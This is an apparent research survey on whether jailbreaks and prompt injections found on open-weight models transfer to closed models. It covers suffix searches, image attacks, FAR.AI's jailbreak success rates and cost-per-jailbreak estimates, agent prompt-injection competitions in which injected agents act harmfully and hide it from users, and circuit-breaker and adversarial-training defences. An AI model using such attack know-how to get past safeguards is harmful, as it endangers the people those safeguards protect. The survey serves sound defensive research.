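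To bound the chance of an unusually large R, Gupta and colleagues build the random arrow from *H* independent draws from a bell curve, rescaled to length 1. The chance that R is at least *t* in size, in either direction, is then no more than 2(1 − t²) raised only in its bracket to the power (H − 1)/2. Since 1 − t² is never larger than exp(−t²), this gives a simpler bound:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

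Meta's Llama 3 8B has 4,096 internal numbers at each layer. With H = 4,096 and t = 0.1, the exponent is −4,095 × 0.01 / 2, or about −20.5, so the chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives is at most about 3 in a billion. With half as many internal numbers, the chance is at most about 7 in 100,000. This kind of transfer is therefore even less likely in larger models, provided that the rotation is random.

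That condition is unlikely to hold exactly. Real models learn from overlapping data, and the rotation between them may not be random, or they may differ by more than a rotation. The researchers acknowledge this and support the proof with experiments.

| What the attacker changes | Models compared | Does the attack carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values of an image classifier | Different classifiers | No |
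| Internal values of a language model | Models from different developers or generations | No |
| Internal values of a language model | 13 versions of one Llama model | Yes, often at full strength |
| The text of a prompt | Different models that take images and text | Yes, at rates that vary by target |

The researchers made the 13 Llama versions by fine-tuning one three-billion-weight model on three datasets and saving copies along the way. When they compared these versions number by number, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, every pair scored above 0.9, while pairs of independently developed models scored below 0.05. But the attacks on language models were unstable, and some runs failed even on the model they targeted. The researchers say this limits what they can conclude.

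The low scores for independent models are compatible with the claim by Angell and colleagues that models share representations, because the two teams measured different things. Rotating a set of points does not change which ones are neighbours. The two networks in the proof would therefore get a perfect score on the nearest-neighbour test, which checks whether models treat the same prompts as similar, even though their internal numbers may have almost nothing in common. That similarity is enough for a text prompt to carry over, because each model converts the words into numbers itself, but it does not help someone who has copied one model's internal numbers.

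An attacker can easily break an open stand-in by manipulating its internals, but a closed service accepts only inputs such as text and images, so the attacker still has to find words or pictures that jailbreak it. This limits what an attacker gains from open weights. Manipulating internals might become more useful if large models converge enough that their internal representations line up. Gupta and colleagues raise that possibility but have not tested how this similarity changes with model size.

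### Why images have been harder to carry over

One of the clearest negative results on transfer comes from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 of them. They used a program to alter images until a model would answer harmful questions, then showed the same images to other models. Despite what they call significant effort, they found it very hard to make an image that worked on many models, even when they prepared it on eight at once.

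The exceptions were pairs of models that had started from identical weights and differed only in that one had more training or additional data. Between these, the images transferred in part. But they failed to transfer between models that had gone through one stage of vision training and models that had gone through two. Schaeffer and colleagues took this failure as a strong hint that the connection between the image-reading part and the language part was critical. They also considered whether an image offers so many things to adjust that the program finds a solution that works on only one model.

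Gupta and colleagues develop the hint about the connection between the image network and the language model. In these models, one network turns the picture into numbers, and an adapter called a projector converts them into a form the language model can use. Developers train each projector separately, and each arranges its internal numbers differently. A pixel change chosen to shift the first model's projector output in a harmful direction shifts the second model's output in some unrelated direction, much as the random rotation does in the proof. An altered image therefore acts like a change to the model's internal values, even though the attacker changed only the input.

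The researchers checked this with 100 ordinary pictures. Just after the projector, no two models represented the pictures similarly. By the final layer, models built on the same language model represented them similarly again. When the researchers bypassed the projector by applying their changes just after it, the attacks transferred.

The explanation is persuasive for the models studied, but it complicates the rule about inputs. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that altered images fool separately trained image classifiers, and pixels are inputs in both cases. Transfer seems to depend on whether the models process the change in similar ways from the point where it enters, which is hard to know before testing.

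Image attacks do sometimes transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an image attack that succeeded an average of 32.26% of the time against commercial models, in a test that left out the most harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues had already noted that other researchers made images transfer when they altered the visible content or aimed for one particular answer instead of a general jailbreak. They also note that most of the largest frontier models don't use a separate adapter, so their explanation may not apply to the closed models that matter most.

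Gupta and colleagues suggest that mismatched internal connections could serve as a natural defence. A company that builds a product from a public language model and its own projector might get some protection against images prepared elsewhere, but it would get none against text.

### What a developer can influence

If closeness makes an open model a good stand-in, a company can look at where close relatives of its closed model come from. Of the sources below, researchers have fairly directly tested only models built on the same open weights. The case for the others is inferred from the experiments above.

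#### Open siblings of closed models

Some companies publish open-weight models alongside their closed ones. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, and Google describes its Gemma models as based on the research and technology behind its closed Gemini models. An open sibling may share training data, methods and safety examples with the closed model. Angell and colleagues found that models from the same family were more similar than models from different families, and that distillation within the Llama family added almost nothing. This suggests that an open sibling could give an attacker the benefits of distillation without the work.

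None of the experiments described here tests whether jailbreaks carry over from Gemma to Gemini, or from gpt-oss to OpenAI's closed models. They might not, because the closed model is usually much larger, its safety training may be newer, and the two models may have been trained differently even if they share a name or maker. A developer is well placed to find out because it has both sets of weights. Before releasing an open model, it could compute the overlap with its closed models and test whether any jailbreaks it finds in the open model also work on the closed ones.

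If the overlap is high, the remedy is less clear. Changing only the safety examples in one sibling's training may not be enough, because Angell and colleagues found that similarity on harmless prompts also predicted transfer. Withholding the open sibling would help only if the next-best stand-in were much worse. To find out, the developer would need to compare how well attacks developed on the sibling and on unrelated open-weight models transfer to the closed model.

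#### Products built on open weights

Many companies download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and offer the result as a service. They keep the fine-tuned weights private, so the product is a closed model by the usual definition, but an attacker can still download the original model.

*One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit jailbreak weaknesses from the released model they were built on, so someone with access only to the original can prepare prompts that work on the fine-tuned product. Gupta and colleagues' results on 13 versions of Llama are consistent with this. The models' internal representations remained so closely aligned after fine-tuning that even attacks on those representations transferred, which normally fail between separately developed models.

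Fine-tuning can also weaken the original model's safeguards. Angell mentioned that almost any further training degrades them considerably, even on harmless data. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer insurance questions, for example, could end up with all the original's weaknesses and a few more. The company would do better to test the finished product against jailbreaks known to work on the original than to rely on the original developer's safety results.

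A company might slow an attacker down by not disclosing which open-weight model its product is built on, but this is weak protection. There are only so many popular open-weight models to try, and the licence or the product's own marketing may reveal the model. The company has more control over the safeguards it puts around the model.

#### Published safety classifiers

The filter models that Meta, OpenAI and Google have released help smaller companies that cannot build their own. Attackers can also use them as stand-ins for the filter on a closed model, rather than for the model itself.

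It is unclear how much this helps against a closed service's private filter, and the studies above do not test it. If a company made its private filter by fine-tuning a published one, the results for products built on open weights suggest that many attacks that get past the published version would also get past the private one. If the company trained its filter separately, with its own examples and definition of harm, the two filters might make quite different mistakes.

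Attacks may transfer better between safety filters than between the models those filters guard, because a filter is a classifier and an attacker only has to change the label it assigns. Papernot and colleagues did this with commercial image classifiers. But those classifiers sorted handwritten digits, and a request disguised enough to get past a safety filter may be unintelligible to the model behind it. Finding out which effect is larger would require testing the filter and the model together.

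A developer can publish a filter that differs from the one it uses itself, and keep changing the private one. The drawback is that outside companies then don't get the developer's best protection.

#### Distillation by rivals

An attacker could make a closer stand-in by distillation, which means training an open-weight model on the closed model's answers, but a rival company may already have done this. If the company releases its model, everyone gets the closer stand-in for free, as happened on a small scale with Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

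Rivals could train on a far larger scale than Angell and colleagues, who made a single pass through a modest set of answers. It is unclear from their results whether the effect would grow to match. Similarity levelled off before the end of even that short training, which suggests that more answers of the same sort might add little. Transfer rose most for the largest models, though, which suggests that a big rival model could make a better copy than the ones they tested. They didn't try longer training or other mixtures of data, so we can't infer the effect of millions of answers from their results.

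The developer of a closed model has limited ways to stop a rival from training an open model on the closed model's answers, since the questions can all be harmless. The volume and pattern of requests might reveal the rival, and the developer can limit requests or close the accounts involved. But a determined rival can spread the requests over many accounts, and other people may publish the model's answers anyway.

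An attacker's best stand-in for a closed model is one that refuses the same requests and is vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Qwen seems to have become a better stand-in for Llama after learning from it, at least for one jailbreak. A rival's copy of a closed model would not necessarily be a good stand-in, because a company that copies the model's abilities but puts little effort into safety may release a model that almost any jailbreak works on. An attacker who succeeded against that copy would learn very little about the original.

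## How often attacks found elsewhere work on closed models

The similarity experiments all used open-weight targets. Researchers have also tested transferred attacks on closed models since 2023, with success rates from about 1% to nearly 100%. The rate depends heavily on which model they attacked and how they counted successes, and also on whether they reused an exact prompt or only a technique.

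### The 2023 attack and a first replication

Zou and colleagues ran their automated search on two versions of Vicuna and two of Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests. They then added the resulting strings of text to 388 new requests, which they sent to closed models. The table gives the share that each model answered.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
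| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request with a simple handwritten addition | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request with one string prepared on all four open models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Four strings in turn, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

The paper's running text gives somewhat higher figures for the last row, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

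Comparing the single string with the handwritten addition gives a rough estimate of white-box leverage, because writing the addition didn't require an open model. The string beat the addition by about 42 percentage points on GPT-3.5, 16 on GPT-4 and 2 on Claude 2. These gaps probably overstate the leverage, since people were already sharing much better handwritten jailbreaks at the time. Working directly on the target also helped a lot. Where the strings failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them answered.

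The attacks' success rate on the closed models rose during the first half of the search on the open models and then began to fall, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (later retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*), Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the procedure and tested the strings on 13 open models. They subtracted each model's success rate without the string from its rate with the string, so requests the model would have answered anyway did not count.

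Transfer depended heavily on how the target had learned to refuse. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On three of these six, the strings from the 2023 recipe did not raise the rate of harmful answers on average. Strings did not transfer reliably between the smaller and larger Llama 2 models in either direction. Even strings prepared on the larger Llama 2 raised its own rate of harmful answers by only 4 points.

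The models trained only to imitate example answers were much easier to break, although some looked just as safe under ordinary questioning. One was a copy of Llama 2 that the researchers trained on the original's answers. It gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests, compared with 1.0% for Starling, a preference-trained model, but the optimised strings broke it quickly. A model that reliably refuses plain requests may therefore still be easy to break with transferred attacks.

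Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Preference training cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 had it too. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers may explain some of it. Meade and colleagues drew few conclusions from the closed models, because OpenAI could have patched them without announcing it and outsiders don't know what filters surround them. They claim only that the 2023 method does not reliably find transferable strings, not that such strings never exist.

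### Exact prompts against newer models

In later tests, the same attack worked far less often on newer models than on GPT-3.5. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates of about 98% on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer attack, prepared on Vicuna, succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 6% on Gemini 1.5 and 4% on Gemini 2.

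Other kinds of attack work better than copied prompts. *JailBound* (2026), published in November, reports that attacks transferred from one Qwen model with 14 billion weights succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro.

In those results, newer models were not consistently harder to attack. The rate was higher on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4.1 (29.5%), and higher on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%). The three Claude models had the lowest rates of the closed models, between 17.5% and 24.2%. Developers may have trained their models against the well-known optimised strings without protecting them as well against other kinds of prompts. This would fit the finding that persona-style jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer better than ciphers, though the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

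An attacker can also learn on one model which jailbreaks to use on another. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama model to train a program to choose among 70 known jailbreaks. The program's choices succeeded 21% of the time on Grok. This was a preliminary test on a single closed model, and the success rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day.

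### Known techniques against the models of July 2026

FAR.AI's leaderboard study provides the fullest evidence on jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of their own. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 modify or follow up on a request. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the researchers tested 1,500. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500 without tailoring them to any particular model.

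The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and the other half state a harmful aim openly. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on 8 requests per area and kept it for that model and area if it worked on at least half.
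2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again required at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the area and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

An answer counted as a success only if a judge model found that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the specific harmful content the researchers had listed in advance. The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak to see which ones the models would answer anyway.

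| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations | Requests answered at least once in ten tries with no jailbreak, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The expert combinations show how readily techniques can carry over between companies. At least 116 of the 500 must have been universal on both Grok and Gemini, though perhaps in different areas, because the successes on the two models add up to 616. But none of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Whatever flaw these techniques exploit, two companies have found ways to stop them at the level of the whole service, including its filters.

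The expert mostly did better by exploiting the same weaknesses as the random jailbreaks, but more often. Across the ten combinations of area and vulnerable model, the success rates of the random and expert jailbreaks were closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.93).

Biology was an exception. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. The expert had found ten on Grok 4.3 but found none on its successor, Grok 4.5, which did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. A developer can evidently fix one area while leaving others vulnerable.

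Many of the rewritten public techniques still work on Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues assumed that exact copies would have done worse because of patching, but they did not measure the difference.

The study also leaves out adaptive attacks, including, by its classification, the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues. Running a separate search for so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. The researchers warn, however, that adaptive attacks can be especially effective on the best-defended models, where fixed prompts stop working. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to static attacks. They also provide little evidence of how much white-box access to an open model helps an attacker, because nobody prepared these attacks on an open stand-in.

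### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

The simpler of FAR.AI's two kinds of cost estimate divides the money spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. By this measure, random search cost about $58 per jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyber alone, Grok's figure was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

This average has a weakness because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and finding a hundred slight variations of the same one lowers the average as much as finding a hundred different ones. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. This attacker tests each combination on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal.

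Expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

Attempts per combination = 8 + *s* × (103 − 8)

Combinations tried = 1 ÷ *w*

Here *s* is the share of combinations that remain after the first 8 requests, and *w* is the average chance that a combination passes both tests. Redundancy is 1 if the successful combinations are all quite different and rises as they share more techniques.

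Suppose that an attempt costs 10 cents, that 10% of combinations pass the first test and that 2% pass both. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 50 combinations on average, for a total of 875 attempts, or $87.50. If redundancy is 2, the estimate doubles to $175.

Excluding biology, the modelled cost ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. Cyber is Grok's cheapest area by the simple average but its most expensive by modelled cost. The ranking of the four models is much more dependable than the dollar amounts, and it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

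For the two models that resisted everything, the study can give only a lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

From this, the researchers calculate that an attacker using random search would probably have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if the pool contains one. They give the same bound for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found nothing. This bound reflects the amount of testing more than any measurement of the safeguards' strength, so it should not be read as the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

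The often-quoted hundredfold gap also assumes that the attacker runs a cheap first test. If the attacker instead confirms every combination in full, the modelled cost for Grok rises to between $719 and $954, while the lower bound for the strongest models stays at $14,200. The gap is then still at least 15 to 20 times. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they count only the charges for using the model.

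### Public competitions

Prize competitions provide a different kind of evidence, because attackers can adjust their attacks based on how a model responds. Gray Swan's competitions test hidden instructions to AI agents (prompt injection) rather than jailbreaks, but they show whether attacks found on one company's model work on another's.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition whose organisers replayed successful attacks on every other model. Attacks found on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the models most vulnerable to attacks found on other models. Attacks that beat strong safeguards seem to have a good chance of beating weaker ones, so practising on an easy open-weight model may be poor preparation for attacking a well-defended closed one.

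Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government institute and several developers on a later competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In nearly all scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing it in the final reply. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

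Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Dziemian and colleagues say the apparent transfer may be inflated because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Participants could also read the agent's whole conversation before attacking, which a real attacker usually cannot do.

The organisers published 95 attacks that had succeeded on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but had not transferred to any closed model. They selected these attacks for having failed elsewhere, so the set can't be used to estimate how often attacks fail to transfer. Andy Zou estimates that 15 to 50% of successful attacks on an open model do transfer.

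Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports rounds as recent as August 2026. Repeated rounds are useful because a fixed set of attacks soon stops reflecting what attackers can do to current models.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the 2023 attack succeeded on GPT-3.5 about 98% of the time, but Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 30%. The gap probably comes from differences in the attack strings, the requests, the judges or the exact version of GPT-3.5.

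Tests on old models can make transfer look much more dangerous than it now is. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the 2023 attack succeeds 43% of the time on average across six targets. Most of that comes from Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where the attack almost always works. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 alone, the average is 7%. Researchers have reasons to keep using old models, such as comparing a new attack with earlier ones, but those results should not count as evidence about current services.

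A judge can count a failed attack as a success or a successful one as a failure. Meade and colleagues used a filter model, Llama Guard, to decide whether replies were harmful, because they considered the earlier practice of searching replies for refusal phrases brittle. They acknowledge that a harmful reply may still be irrelevant or useless. They also cut every reply off at 64 tokens, roughly 50 words, which is enough to see that a model has begun to comply but seldom enough to see whether its help is useful.

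A stricter judge misses some real jailbreaks. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated judge had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. This could hide some universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini. It is less likely to explain the zeros for the strongest models, because the staff found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

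The number of tries can affect the success rate even more than the judge does. In the 2023 results, the rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 47.4% with one string to 86.6% when the researchers counted a success with any of four strings. For PaLM 2, they also drew eight answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any answer complied. An attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that succeeded 12% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 reached 44% with repeated tries.

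If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Real attacks don't follow this rule closely. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacking model's prompt injections succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol with one try. The rule predicts about 25% after ten tries, but the actual figure was 7.3%. The attacker probably kept succeeding in the same few vulnerable situations and failing in the rest. Counting the best of many tries is reasonable for a patient attacker, but only if the closed service would allow that many without reacting.

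The most serious fault is the lack of a comparison with attacks made without a stand-in. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* shows that a success rate alone can be misleading. Images prepared on an open model got harmful answers from GPT-5 in 26% of cases, but the unaltered requests got them in 24%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate was 20% with the attack and 30% without it, so the attack apparently made harmful answers less likely.

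The 21% that Shukla and colleagues found on Grok may also include requests that Grok would have answered without a jailbreak, which would make the jailbreaks' contribution smaller. On their test set, 15 open-weight models answered an average of 44% of the requests with no jailbreak.

Measuring white-box leverage also requires comparable attacks made without the open model. The closest example is the simple handwritten addition that Zou and colleagues used in 2023. None of the studies above fairly compares the two kinds of attack on the closed models of 2026, so white-box leverage against those models remains unknown.

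### Open models as attackers

Capable open-weight models can help an attacker even if no jailbreak transfers from them. In FAR.AI's study, for example, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests and to write sample answers, from which they built the scoring lists for their judge. They also had open-weight models rate the requests, because closed models often refused to. An attacker could automate the same work with the same models. This benefit comes from the models' compliance and, unlike white-box leverage, doesn't require them to resemble the target.

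Stronger open models could also make better stand-ins for closed models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that prompts found on smaller or different open models often failed on the largest one it tested, and recommends using larger open models to find attacks that transfer widely. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* attributes its weak results on frontier models to the small size of its stand-in. Neither paper shows that attacks would transfer well from a stand-in as large as the target, and the strength of the target's safeguards may matter more than its size.

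In *Climbing the Hill*, an attacking model trained against GPT-5.6 Terra had a 2.9% success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol, a more robust sibling. The paper calls the transferred attack weak. The result shows how well a trained attacker can do against a stronger model it hasn't trained on, but it doesn't test attacks developed on open models, because both targets are closed.

A weak attack may still be a useful starting point for further training. When the researchers began training against Terra itself, their attacker succeeded only 6.1% of the time when given ten tries, and further training raised this to 45.0%. They could not afford to repeat this on Sol, which costs much more to query. A real attacker would face the same expense, and the developer might notice the traffic.

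## Whether circuit breakers and adversarial training hold against transferred attacks

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every fixed jailbreak that FAR.AI tried, but the tests covered complete services, including their filters, so the results don't show how much the models' own training contributed. Other researchers have tested training methods separately, mostly on small open-weight models. The two main methods are circuit breakers, mentioned earlier, and adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks made for it. Both can block most attack strings found by automated search. They have done far worse against people and programs that attacked the defended model directly, and one early form of adversarial training also let through more than half of a set of ordinary-language prompts prepared elsewhere.

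### How circuit breakers work

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that it leaves the model able to produce harmful content, so a jailbreak that gets past the refusal can elicit that content. They designed circuit breakers to disrupt the harmful answer itself. People can ask for weapon instructions in countless ways, but the instructions are much the same whichever prompt produces them, so a defence aimed at the answer shouldn't have to anticipate the prompt. Andy Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson worked on both this defence and the 2023 attack.

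Circuit breaker training needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains short harmful requests and answers, which the researchers had a model without safeguards write. They then removed any that closely resembled the requests in their test. In models that already refuse well, such as Llama 3, a harmful request would trigger a refusal, but the training needs the model to be in the state it is in when it helps. For these models, the researchers found it practical to drop the requests and keep only the harmful answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. For Llama 3, the researchers also added proper refusals to this set so the model would not forget how to refuse.

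They then compare two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. Both copies read the same text, and a program compares their representations of it at two layers. For harmful text *x*, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

L_harm = max(0, cos(r_old(x), r_new(x)))

Here r_old and r_new are the representations in the frozen copy and the copy being trained. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle is wider. Training turns the new representation of harmful text away from the old one until the two are at right angles. Because the loss takes the maximum of the cosine and zero, turning it further does not lower the loss.

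For harmless text, the loss is the distance between the two representations:

L_keep = ‖r_old(x) − r_new(x)‖

This penalises any change, so the model should handle ordinary requests as it did before. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_harm + α(t/2T) · L_keep

where α is a constant. At the start all the weight is on disrupting harmful text, and by the last step the two losses count equally. The researchers trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one processor.

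After this training, the later layers no longer receive the representations they need to continue a harmful answer, and the model often produces gibberish. In one test, Zou and colleagues wrote the opening words of a harmful answer for the model. The representations began to diverge as the model read those words, before it wrote any of its own.

Circuit breakers made attacks much less successful in the first results, from June 2024. The researchers tested plain requests and nine kinds of attack, some of which used the model's weights. The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Llama's score on a test of conversation and instruction-following fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. The team also built Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. The average success rate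 against Cygnet was 0.8%, and the only attack that worked changed the model's internal values, which a user of a closed service cannot do.

Even if circuit breakers don't need examples of every attack, they still need examples of the harms they are meant to prevent. When Zou and colleagues trained separate versions on six categories of harm, each version protected best against harms similar to those in its training set.

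### Adversarial training as a contest

Adversarial training started with image classifiers. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give its standard form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The model f has weights θ, x is an input and y is the right response. The inner part represents the attacker, who chooses from a permitted set T(x) the change δ that maximizes the model's loss L. The outer part represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the training data. The attacker then tries again on the new weights.

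With language models, the attacker usually wants one particular harmful answer, ŷ. The inner step therefore looks for the δ that makes ŷ most likely, and the outer step makes a refusal *y* more likely and ŷ less likely in reply to the altered prompt:

min over θ of −E[ log f_θ(y | x + δ) − log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) ]

Developers usually add a term that rewards good answers to ordinary questions, because otherwise the model can learn to refuse everything. The methods differ mainly in T, the set of changes the attacker may make during training.

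#### Training on attacking text

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench* (2024), trains a model against attacks that add text to the prompt. It finds this text with the automated search from the 2023 attack, which takes about 20 minutes per prompt even on a small model. To save time, the researchers keep a pool of 180 attacks and improve them throughout training. At each of 500 steps, they take eight attacks from the pool, improve them against the model's current weights and train the model on the results. Every 50 steps, they restart a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training took 16 hours on eight processors.

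The table compares the result with Zephyr, a similar model without this defence. It gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Zephyr | Zephyr with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings searched for on the model itself | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| Strings prepared on other models | 60.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary-language prompts that a program wrote against the model itself | 67.8% | 61.9% |
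| Ordinary-language prompts prepared elsewhere | 70.2% | 54.9% |

R2D2 works very well against the kind of attack it was trained on, whichever model the attacker used to prepare it. It helps only a little against prompts in ordinary language. *HarmBench* acknowledges that the gains are smaller for attacks unlike those in training and suggests training on several kinds at once. A developer who tested only the transferred strings would have given a perfect score to a model that complied with 55% of another set of transferred prompts.

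#### Training on changes inside the model

Text is awkward to search because it comes in whole tokens. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker who can only type has to pick from the embeddings of real tokens. An attacker who can edit the embeddings can shift them slightly in any direction and follow the gradient. Xhonneux and colleagues use this easier attack for training, in a method they call continuous adversarial training. The permitted set is every δ that moves each token's embedding by no more than a radius ε:

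T(x) = {δ : ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every token i}

Ten steps are enough to find an attack. One update of the model took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, and R2D2's full training needed at least 299 times as much compute.

Latent adversarial training applies perturbations inside the network rather than to its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to defend models against classes of attack left out of training. The rationale, also given in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), is that deeper layers hold more abstract concepts, so perturbing them can trigger failures for which nobody has yet found a prompt.

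That first version pushed the model away from good answers in general. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, push it towards a specific harmful answer instead. If *h* is the part of the model that turns text into internal values and *g* is the part that turns those values into an answer, the training solves

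min over θ of Σ L(g(h(x) + δ), y)

where δ is the bounded change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The researchers make such changes at four layers, spread through the network. On Llama 3 8B, they combined this with changes to the embeddings. An attacking program that wrote ordinary-language prompts then succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 8.9% on the original model and 14.3% after further refusal training alone.

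### Why internal changes help against text

Outsiders cannot directly change a closed model's internal values, but training against such changes can still help because text affects a model only through those values. If a model refuses a harmful request at every point within a distance ε of that request's usual internal values, it also refuses any text that produces values within that distance. This includes text that nobody has thought of, so the developer does not have to search for it.

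However, the regions used in practice are too small for this to be the whole explanation. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are about 1.4 lengths apart, so swapping one word for an unrelated one could easily move the input 14 times as far as the training allowed, and most text attacks change many words.

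The protection does extend beyond the region. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same training on a Gemma model without the internal attacks, its resistance to text attacks did not improve, so the extra training alone cannot explain the gain. Across several versions of that model, resistance to internal changes correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with resistance to attack strings found by search. This correlation is weaker evidence than the training run without internal attacks, because it comes from only a few versions of one small model.

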